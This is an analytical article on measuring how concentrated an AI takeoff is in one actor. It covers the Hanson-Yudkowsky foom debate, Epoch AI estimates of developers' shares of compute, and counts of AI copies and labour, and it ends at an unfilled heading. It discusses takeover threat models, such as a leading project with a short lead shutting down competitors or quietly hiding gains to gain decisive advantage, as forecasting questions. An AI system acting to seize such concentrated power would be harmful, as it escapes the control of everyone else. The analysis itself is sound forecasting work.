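# Measuring how concentrated an AI takeoff is in one actor

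## What does it mean for an AI takeoff to be local?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is local to the degree that its gains go to one actor, such as a single company or research project, and global to the degree that they go to the world at large. At the local extreme, one project becomes more capable than everyone else combined. At the global extreme, thousands of firms and their AI systems improve at about the same pace, buying from and copying one another. How local a takeoff is affects who would be in control afterwards. The aims of one system, or of the people who command it, may determine what happens to everyone else after a local takeoff, while the outcome of a global one depends on markets, laws and bargaining among many parties.

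### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The distinction comes from an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from the argument, which took place in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in ability. Both men expected machine intelligence to bring much faster growth, but they disagreed about whether one project could outstrip the rest of the world.

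Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make an investor believe in such a plan. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built working hypertext and first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart saw before almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team on that plan for years, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

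Hanson then listed factors that make the winners of a contest more or less unequal. Gaps widen when early wins make later ones more likely, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when firms need inputs from each other, when information leaks, and when competitors share standards. The common ancestor of all life on Earth seems to have wiped out all its rivals, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily during the spread of farming and industry. Yudkowsky complained in a comment that the post, titled "Friendliness Factors", should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

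Yudkowsky's own case started from a feedback loop. Scientists add to human knowledge without changing the brains that do the work. An AI able to redesign itself would improve the system that makes the improvements, so each gain could speed up the search for the next. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The process dies out if k is below one and keeps growing if k is above one. The gains would also tend to stay where they arose. The AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. A change to one program's code was also of little use to another, so a system could alter its own code much more easily than it could sell the alteration.

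Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in incompatible forms and then settle on a common one. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to pool their improvements. Near the end Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and tied it to how AI improves. If progress comes mostly from content, meaning the many small components and the knowledge inside a system, then a whole industry might grow very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. A local takeoff would need many deep insights into architecture, the system's overall design, in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

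A seemingly strong economic objection to Yudkowsky's position is that if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the nation with the most should pull ever further ahead, and this does not happen. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, answered that knowledge does not stay inside one country. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Returns may compound in both cases, but whether the leader pulls away depends on how much of its progress spreads to others.

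Whether a takeoff is local depends mainly on whether improvements in AI spread between projects, as technology spreads between countries, or stay within one, as genes stay within a species. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes both extremes. In the local extreme, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and a seven-day lead grows during the takeoff until the leader can shut down its competitors. In the global extreme, there are many projects, each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself, and nobody solves 90% of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88%. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else, and to a lesser degree because AI designs were incompatible. He partly conceded the point about incompatibility. Open-source chess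 programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's argument, had persuaded him that the global picture was "not completely unthinkable".

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's forecasts, finds that events since then have clearly favoured Hanson on sharing. AI developers have converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose helps with many others. Some commenters on the review disagreed, pointing out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and that two language models still cannot pass what they have learned directly to each other. The review and the commenters can both be right, since developers share methods far more readily than models share what they have learned. The finding concerns the reason that Yudkowsky had ranked second, and it provides little evidence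 about how large the returns on self-improvement will be.

Hanson came back to the subject in 2022 with *Foom Update*, which observes that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. Hanson called this weak evidence against one system ending up vastly ahead. It is weak because the competitors in the story of the seven-day lead are also nearly equal before the takeoff.

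### Locality, speed and continuity

People often confuse locality with two other properties, speed and continuity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures speed by the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Continuity is whether progress keeps to its earlier trend or jumps above it. Progress can be very fast and still continuous, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is devoted to this distinction. The writer Tobias Baumann proposes to track how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a growing fraction of economic activity. This fraction covers all AI systems together, so it would be the same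 whether one company owned them or ten thousand did.

Hanson's own forecast is the clearest example of a fast takeoff that is global, since it doesn't require any one actor to pull ahead. In the debate, he predicted a transition, lasting several years, to worldwide growth 100 to 1,000 times faster than today's. The economy now doubles in about fifteen years, so it would then double every eight weeks at the slow end of that range and in less than a week at the fast end.

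If one actor has capacity A and everyone else together has R, the actor's share is A/(A + R). This share depends only on the ratio of A to R, which grows at the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose the actor starts with 1% of the world's capacity. If both sides double every month, the world's capacity rises 4,096-fold in a year and the actor still has 1%. If the rest of the world doubles once a year and the actor doubles four times a year, the ratio rises eightfold annually, and the actor's share reaches about 7% after one year, 39% after two and 84% after three. Only the second takeoff is local, even though the world's total capacity grows far more slowly in it.

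Locality does not require a jump either. In the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Christiano's slow takeoff and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios both have large changes to the world before the critical threshold, an intelligence explosion, and no discontinuity. They differ only on whether a single project can get massively ahead, which the table pairs with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. However, the table explains "discontinuity" as one project suddenly having much better AI than everyone else combined, which again confuses locality with a jump.

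### Why "local" needs a number

A takeoff can fall anywhere between these two extremes, depending partly on what drives it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that an explosion driven by software alone would leave power strongly concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also involved chip technology would spread power along the semiconductor supply chain, and one that involved the whole industrial base would spread it more widely still. Words like "far ahead" do not capture these differences of degree.

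The 2008 debate suffered because Hanson and Yudkowsky had no common unit and estimated growth over different periods. Hanson took Yudkowsky's scenario to involve growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, with capacity measured by something like economic product. He reasoned that the world holds about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so an AI able to take it over would need roughly that much more capacity than one person, and it would start with far less than one person has. Yudkowsky spoke of two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and advanced nanotechnology, with some more to follow.

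Any measure of locality has to settle four matters, the first of which is what counts as one actor. It could be a single AI system, the firm that owns it, that firm together with the company that rents it computers, or a country. The choice changes the result a good deal, because a country may hold most of the world's AI chips while none of its companies holds a third of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly had a single project in mind, so a single firm or project is the natural unit for their dispute.

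A measure of concentration also has to specify a quantity, which could be the inputs to AI, the systems' capabilities, or their output. The choice matters a lot in the UberTool example. As long as the company hides its improvements and sells only a few minor patents, its share of economic output stays tiny, however capable it has become. A measure of output would therefore show the takeover only once it was under way.

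The choice of total matters just as much. If a firm controls 30% of the mental work done by AI, and AI does a tenth of all mental work, the firm's share of all mental work is only 3%. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a global takeoff might leave biological humans behind, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a brain, so gains could be spread evenly among AI systems and still miss most people. Comparing the leader with its rivals instead of with a total can also mislead. Hanson noted that as the number of competitors grows, the best of them exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more.

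Finally, a measure may report a level, a growth rate or a duration. In the example above, the fast-growing actor holds 39% of the world's capacity at the end of the second year but accounts for 55% of that year's growth. Durations can also mislead, because the capability gap they represent depends on how fast capability is growing. A seven-day lead makes the leader a little over 1% more capable than the runner-up if capability doubles once a year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every day.

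The candidate measures make these choices differently, and describing them requires a few terms. Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. Its usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the rated 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, which are the common unit of AI output. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

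| Measure | What one counts for the actor | What one sets it against |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | AI chips that it owns or uses, in H100e | All AI chips in the world |
| Share of AI cognitive labour | Running copies of its AI systems, weighted by speed and quality | All such labour by AI systems |
| Share of AI served | Tokens, users or revenue | The whole market |
| Lead in months | The capability of its best model | The best model of its nearest rival |
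| Share of economic output | The value that it produces | Gross world product, the value of everything produced in a year |
| Independence | Chips, money, data and ideas that it supplies itself | Those that it gets from others |

Economists also summarize all the shares in a market with one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

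## What share of the world's AI compute does one actor own or use?

At the end of 2025, Google, the largest owner of AI chips, held about a quarter of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, which probably used more compute than any other developer, used between 9% and 15% of the total, depending on which chips the total includes. Both figures are based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch estimates how much computing power chipmakers have sold, then which companies bought it, then which developers use it for AI work.

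### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates chip sales from chipmakers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. Epoch divides a chip's revenue by its average price to get the number sold, then converts that number into H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing the chip's peak speed with an H100's. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and Google's TPUv7 about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e.

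Some of these chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because the company supplies most of the world's AI compute and has many customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them spends. Epoch takes the individual shares from analysts, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta for 9.3%, and compares them with what the buyers report investing in buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept buying a constant 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output, Nvidia's part of Meta's investment would have shrunk in 2025, which is implausible during an AI building boom. Epoch therefore raised Meta's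 share to about 13%.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that. Epoch also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch doubts that enough chips are smuggled to narrow the gap much, since that would take millions.

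Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a 90% interval, which it finds by running the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Two owners' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* explains that part of each interval comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and an error there would move both owners' estimates in the same direction.

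### From gigawatts to chips in use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so ownership figures are almost useless for measuring their compute. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates the compute each developer has available for research, training and inference (running finished models). OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has disclosed the electrical capacity behind its computing, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips.

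Epoch gives a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts are the power drawn by computing equipment alone, not the power drawn by whole data centres, including cooling. If the figure covered whole data centres, OpenAI would have just over a million H100e, which Epoch finds surprisingly low. After allowing for rounding and possible mistakes in the disclosure, Epoch reaches a median estimate of 1,950 megawatts of equipment power.

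Epoch then estimates which chips drew this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if all the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are all GB200s. A fleet of 1,950 megawatts would come to 1.3 million H100e in the first case and 2.4 million in the second. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's actual mix averages about 890 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

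OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its compute. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, this implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, very close to the estimate from electrical power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power implies 384,000 H100e and spending implies 506,000. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is therefore better established than its growth during the year, which was 4.5-fold based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending.

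The evidence on the other developers is weaker. For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widens its interval because OpenAI had a motive to understate a competitor's capacity. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Evidence from construction supports a high figure. One Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

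Estimating the compute used by Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, requires more guesswork. Epoch estimates that 69% of the 5 million H100e that Google owned was installed and running, or 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that business customers' use of DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half, and that DeepMind and its consumer products took 57% of the other half. Together, these make up 46% of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100e. By a similar calculation, Epoch assigns about half of Meta's running chips to its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the rest mainly to systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch describes that split as rough and "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis,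 about which its parent company, SpaceX, has published a lot.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the resulting figures for December 2025. The last three columns below show each developer's median as a share of three possible world totals.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of 12 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
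| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 51% | 38% | 31% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Both shares are low whichever was ahead. Even the top of DeepMind's interval is only 16% of 16 million H100e.

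### Why the total matters so much

The three totals differ because chips take time to install. The 20 million H100e are all the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, including chips still in transit or waiting for a data centre. OpenAI's 1.74 million are chips in operation, so dividing them by 20 million understates its share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) proposes estimating the operating total by counting only what chipmakers had sold some months earlier. This gives about 16 million with a lag of one quarter and about 12 million with a lag of two. Sales were growing so quickly that the last quarter of 2025 accounted for a fifth of all the AI compute sold by then, so even a short lag changes the total substantially.

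Some evidence supports the shorter lag. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. On the other hand, Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, so it may record revenue well before a cloud company receives the hardware. On this evidence, 11% seems a better central estimate of OpenAI's share than 15%, which is also slightly inflated because a longer lag would mean that OpenAI itself had fewer of the newest chips running.

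The total also has smaller gaps. Epoch's data on owners cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not the chips that Meta designs for itself, which it made in small numbers in 2025. The list of users leaves out the leading Chinese developers, and also the internal labs of Microsoft and Amazon, whose compute Epoch knows little about. Nobody has a full account of who uses the remaining half or more of the world's AI compute. Epoch's likely candidates include smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

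### Owned share and used share

Google owns by far the most AI compute, while OpenAI owns almost none but uses slightly more than any other actor. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about locality was over whether one project could outstrip the rest, and a project's current strength depends on the compute it can use. Google's quarter of the world's chips therefore greatly overstates its position, because most of them serve outside customers or Google's ordinary products.

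Ownership affects what an actor could do later. If Google had given DeepMind every chip it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had 3.4 million H100e, or 21% of 16 million, about twice its actual share. Contracts with cloud customers make a sudden switch difficult, but only until they expire. A developer that rents its compute has no comparable reserve, and the companies it rents from could become its competitors.

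Used shares can also change quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Memphis data centre (about 280,000 H100e) and part of the second for $1.25 billion a month. The first data centre alone equalled almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using five months earlier, and the deal did not change SpaceX's owned share.

### What has changed in 2026

Epoch's estimates of compute by user, released in September 2026, stop at December 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is piecemeal. The best figure is for SpaceX, whose two Memphis sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Excluding the chips rented to Anthropic, SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e, nearly double what it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, to Google from October 2026.

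Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and its president testified that its spending would reach $50 billion in 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic may be paying well above the usual rate for the Memphis chips.

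The world total has kept growing. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Dividing a developer's old figure by a new world total would therefore give a share that is far too low.

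In May 2026, Epoch cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch expected this to mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier, while the world's compute would roughly triple. As a rough projection, these growth rates would raise OpenAI's share of operating compute from 11% to about 15%. Anthropic, which started from 1.4 gigawatts, would be roughly level with OpenAI.

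### Where the shares may go

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is the earliest of the detailed forecasts. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, which would make the world's AI compute grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of that memory would limit growth. The largest two or three users would each have 15% to 20% of the total, up from 5% to 10% in early 2025, because rising revenue would let them outbid everyone else. Dean projected that OpenAI would have 20% if it stayed in the lead, followed by Google's advanced AI work with 16%.

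Dean's forecast has held up well so far. For the months around the end of 2025, Dean expected the leading company to have 9% of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million. Dean counted all chips produced, so the fair comparison is with Epoch's total of 20 million H100e sold. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 9% of that. Dean forecasts 14% for the year to March 2027. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in 2026 while the world's grows threefold, OpenAI will reach about 12% of all chips sold, slightly behind Dean's forecast.

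In an illustration from Epoch, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. The starting point is realistic, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025.

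However, this result depends heavily on how fast everyone else's compute is assumed to grow. If the world total only triples each year while the two labs' compute quadruples, everyone else's growth has to slow from 2.75-fold in the first year to less than 1.3-fold in the fifth. If everyone else's compute kept tripling instead, the ratio of the labs' compute to theirs would rise from 0.25 to 1.05 over the five years, and the labs' share would reach only 51%. The labs' growth rate is also uncertain. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 measured by electrical power, but only 3.2-fold measured by spending, which is barely faster than the world's. Even if the two labs reached 80%, each would have about 40% if they stayed equal, so neither would have more than all other actors combined.

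Epoch gives reasons to expect the growth to slow. The labs can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the compute it builds, but once they use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. To keep quadrupling their compute from that position, the labs would need this investment to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. However, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Campbell Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on the leading developers.

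These limits affect how much compute exists more than who holds it. If two labs together reached 80% of the world's compute and then grew at the same rate as the world total, they would keep their 80%. A slowdown would prevent concentration only if chipmakers became unable to fill the labs' orders while other buyers still held most of the chips.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel (2026), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects concentration to come sooner. He estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for the two labs, and expects their share to keep rising because they earn more from each chip than other buyers do. A Chinese summary of the forecast, 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, adds that the labs would be taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. It also says that each generation of chips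 does three to five times as much work per watt as the one before, so recent additions soon provide more compute than everything installed earlier.

The labs' share of total compute is an average of their shares of everything added so far, so it cannot pass 50% until they take more than half of new capacity. For Patel's forecast to hold, the labs must take clearly more than half of new compute in 2028. This is a much stronger claim than the observation that they take a third today.

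### What chip counts leave out

An H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, which is only one of the things that determine how much AI work a chip can do. Memory often matters more when a model is writing text because, as Dean explains, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory at each step. Cerebras's WSE-3 chip reads data from memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 but has only about half as much memory. Dean expected the leading company to build its own inference chips by 2027, each with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200. Ten thousand of them would be a million H100e by Epoch's measure, but the equivalent of two million H100s by memory speed.

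Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per H100e rose by about 77%. If newer chips are the main cause, a developer expanding faster than the world has a larger share of agent capacity than of H100e, because its chips are newer than average.

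Chip counts also don't show how busy the chips are or what they are used for. Epoch counts compute as "used" if it is available to a developer, so some of it may be idle. Dean assumed that chips run at 40% of their peak speed in training and about 10% when serving customers. The purpose matters for a takeoff because research compute improves the next model, while serving customers earns money. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training. Epoch finds weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million for this, so the developer with the most compute overall may not have had the most for research.

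The most serious omission is software. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so researchers speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Suppose a developer with 11% of the world's chips made its software ten times as efficient and kept the method secret, like the imaginary UberTool. Its share of effective compute would rise to 55%, while its share of chips would remain 11%.

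## What share of all AI cognitive labour does one actor control?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably ran between 11% and 28% of the AI copies at work in the world. Its share of AI cognitive labour, the mental work those copies did, is far less certain because it also depends on how many copies of a weaker model one copy of a better model is worth.

Many writers on takeoff care more about AI cognitive labour than about chips, because a chip can sit idle, select advertisements or train a model that nobody uses yet. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* argues that labour limits economic growth, and that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, while the human population cannot grow that fast. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, the workforce would grow as fast as the chips that run it. The blog post *Counting AGIs* makes the same point about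 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would affect the economy about as much as doubling the US workforce, but AGI would change almost nothing if each one needed so much compute that only a few could run.

### How to count AI labour

An actor's AI cognitive labour can be written as a product:

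labour = (compute given to running models ÷ compute per copy) × speed × quality

The bracketed term is the number of copies running at once. The actor's share is its labour divided by the total labour of all actors.

The compute each copy needs depends on the size of the model and how much text the copy has to process at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates what the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of all AI compute, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model. They could have produced 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with very long ones. At 35 tokens a second per user, the slowest speed Epoch allowed, that is enough for 570 million simultaneous sessions with short requests or 14 million with very long ones. Agents typically make long requests. Artificial Analysis, a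 benchmarking company, directly measures how many agents a computer system can run by replaying real coding work on it until the agents become too slow. Outsiders know too little about the leading closed models to do the same for them.

Copies and speed also trade off against each other. Dean worked through a case with a thousand specialised chips running a model of ten trillion parameters. The chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each if they held as many copies as memory allows, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each if they were set up for speed. The faster setup has 440 times fewer copies, each 30 times as fast, so its total output is about fifteen times lower. A developer might still prefer it, since some work has to be done one step after another and extra copies don't speed that up. Multiplying copies by speed is therefore only a rough measure, because it counts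 fifty slow copies the same as one copy fifty times as fast.

Judging by chip figures, OpenAI probably had between 11% and 28% of all AI copies at the end of 2025. It used about 11% of the world's operating AI compute, so it also had about 11% of the copies if everyone else gave the same fraction of their compute to running models and needed as much compute per copy. However, many of the world's AI chips recommend videos or model proteins, which few people would call cognitive labour. Counting only the chips of the five largest developers would raise OpenAI's share to 28%. That is probably too high, because smaller developers and freely downloadable models also do some of the work.

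### How many copies are there?

The absolute numbers are uncertain, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI from autumn 2025 shows. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it to run models. From these figures and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The next step is to decide how many tokens make up a human working day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would give OpenAI 80 million "digital workers". But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would give OpenAI 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides a company's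 compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, and gives about 100,000 digital workers. All of these estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Most of this uncertainty matters less for locality than for comparing AI systems with people, which requires knowing how many tokens equal a human working day. When we compare one AI developer with another, the same conversion applies to both and cancels out. Differences between their models, such as one needing half as many tokens as the other for the same task, do not cancel out.

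The best-known count for a single leading company is in Dean's 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario. Dean expected the leader to have about 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027 and to use 6% of it to run AI researchers. According to the forecast's summary, this would be enough for about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is less than half as much text. Both versions depend on the scenario's very rapid progress. Dean assumed that AI-made improvements would shrink the best model from ten trillion parameters to two trillion during 2027, while it went from matching a typical human researcher to far surpassing every one.

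*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. It calculates how many Nvidia GB300 chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could equip, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Using the most capable models around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Because a full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, this equals roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at any moment. The estimate is a projection of what the hardware could support once installed, and some of the chips will reach data centres late.

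The two forecasts are roughly consistent. The leader in Dean's forecast would have 15% to 20% of the world's compute and use 6% of that to run AI researchers, which is about 1% of the world total. One per cent of Li and Bye's agents is between 330,000 and 1.7 million, a range that includes both of Dean's figures, 600,000 and a million. Some of this agreement is luck, because Dean's copies would run on chips designed for the purpose and about twelve times as fast as the 35 tokens a second in Epoch's calculation.

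### How much is a better copy worth?

The same hardware could run far more agents if they used a model that needs less compute. Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents this estimate as the upper bound. It is 11 to 57 times the figure for the most capable models.

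An unweighted count therefore gives a larger share to whoever runs the model that needs the least compute per copy. Suppose two firms have the same number of chips, and one runs a top model while the other runs DeepSeek V4 Pro. By Li and Bye's figures, the first firm would have only 2% to 8% of the agents. It would have half the labour only if each of its copies counted as much as 11 to 57 of the other firm's.

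An actor's share of the labour can depend heavily on this weight. In an invented example, one actor has 15% of all running copies, its rivals have the other 85%, and all copies run at the same speed. If each of the actor's copies counts as w rival copies, its share is 15w/(15w + 85).

| Rival copies that one of the actor's copies counts for | The actor's share of AI labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
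| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

The actor's share passes one half when each of its copies is worth about 5.7 of its rivals' copies. So whether it does more work than all its rivals combined could depend on whether each copy is worth four of theirs or eight, and nobody can measure quality precisely enough to tell.

Prices are one possible guide to the relative value of different models' tokens. According to Epoch AI, some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Customers who could use either and choose Opus must think one of its tokens is worth at least five of Kimi's, while those who choose Kimi must think it is worth less than that. Prices therefore only mark the point where some buyers switch models. They also include the developer's profit,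 and one model may need more tokens than the other to finish the same job.

Performance on tasks is a more direct guide to how much a copy of each model should count, but the weight depends on the task. If both models translate a letter equally well, a copy of the stronger model counts as one copy of the weaker. If the stronger model needs a tenth of the attempts to repair a program, it counts as ten. The weight is infinite for problems that no number of copies of the weaker model could solve, however long they ran. Any average over all tasks therefore depends on how common and valuable those problems are.

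### Would a monopoly on the best AI mean all the labour?

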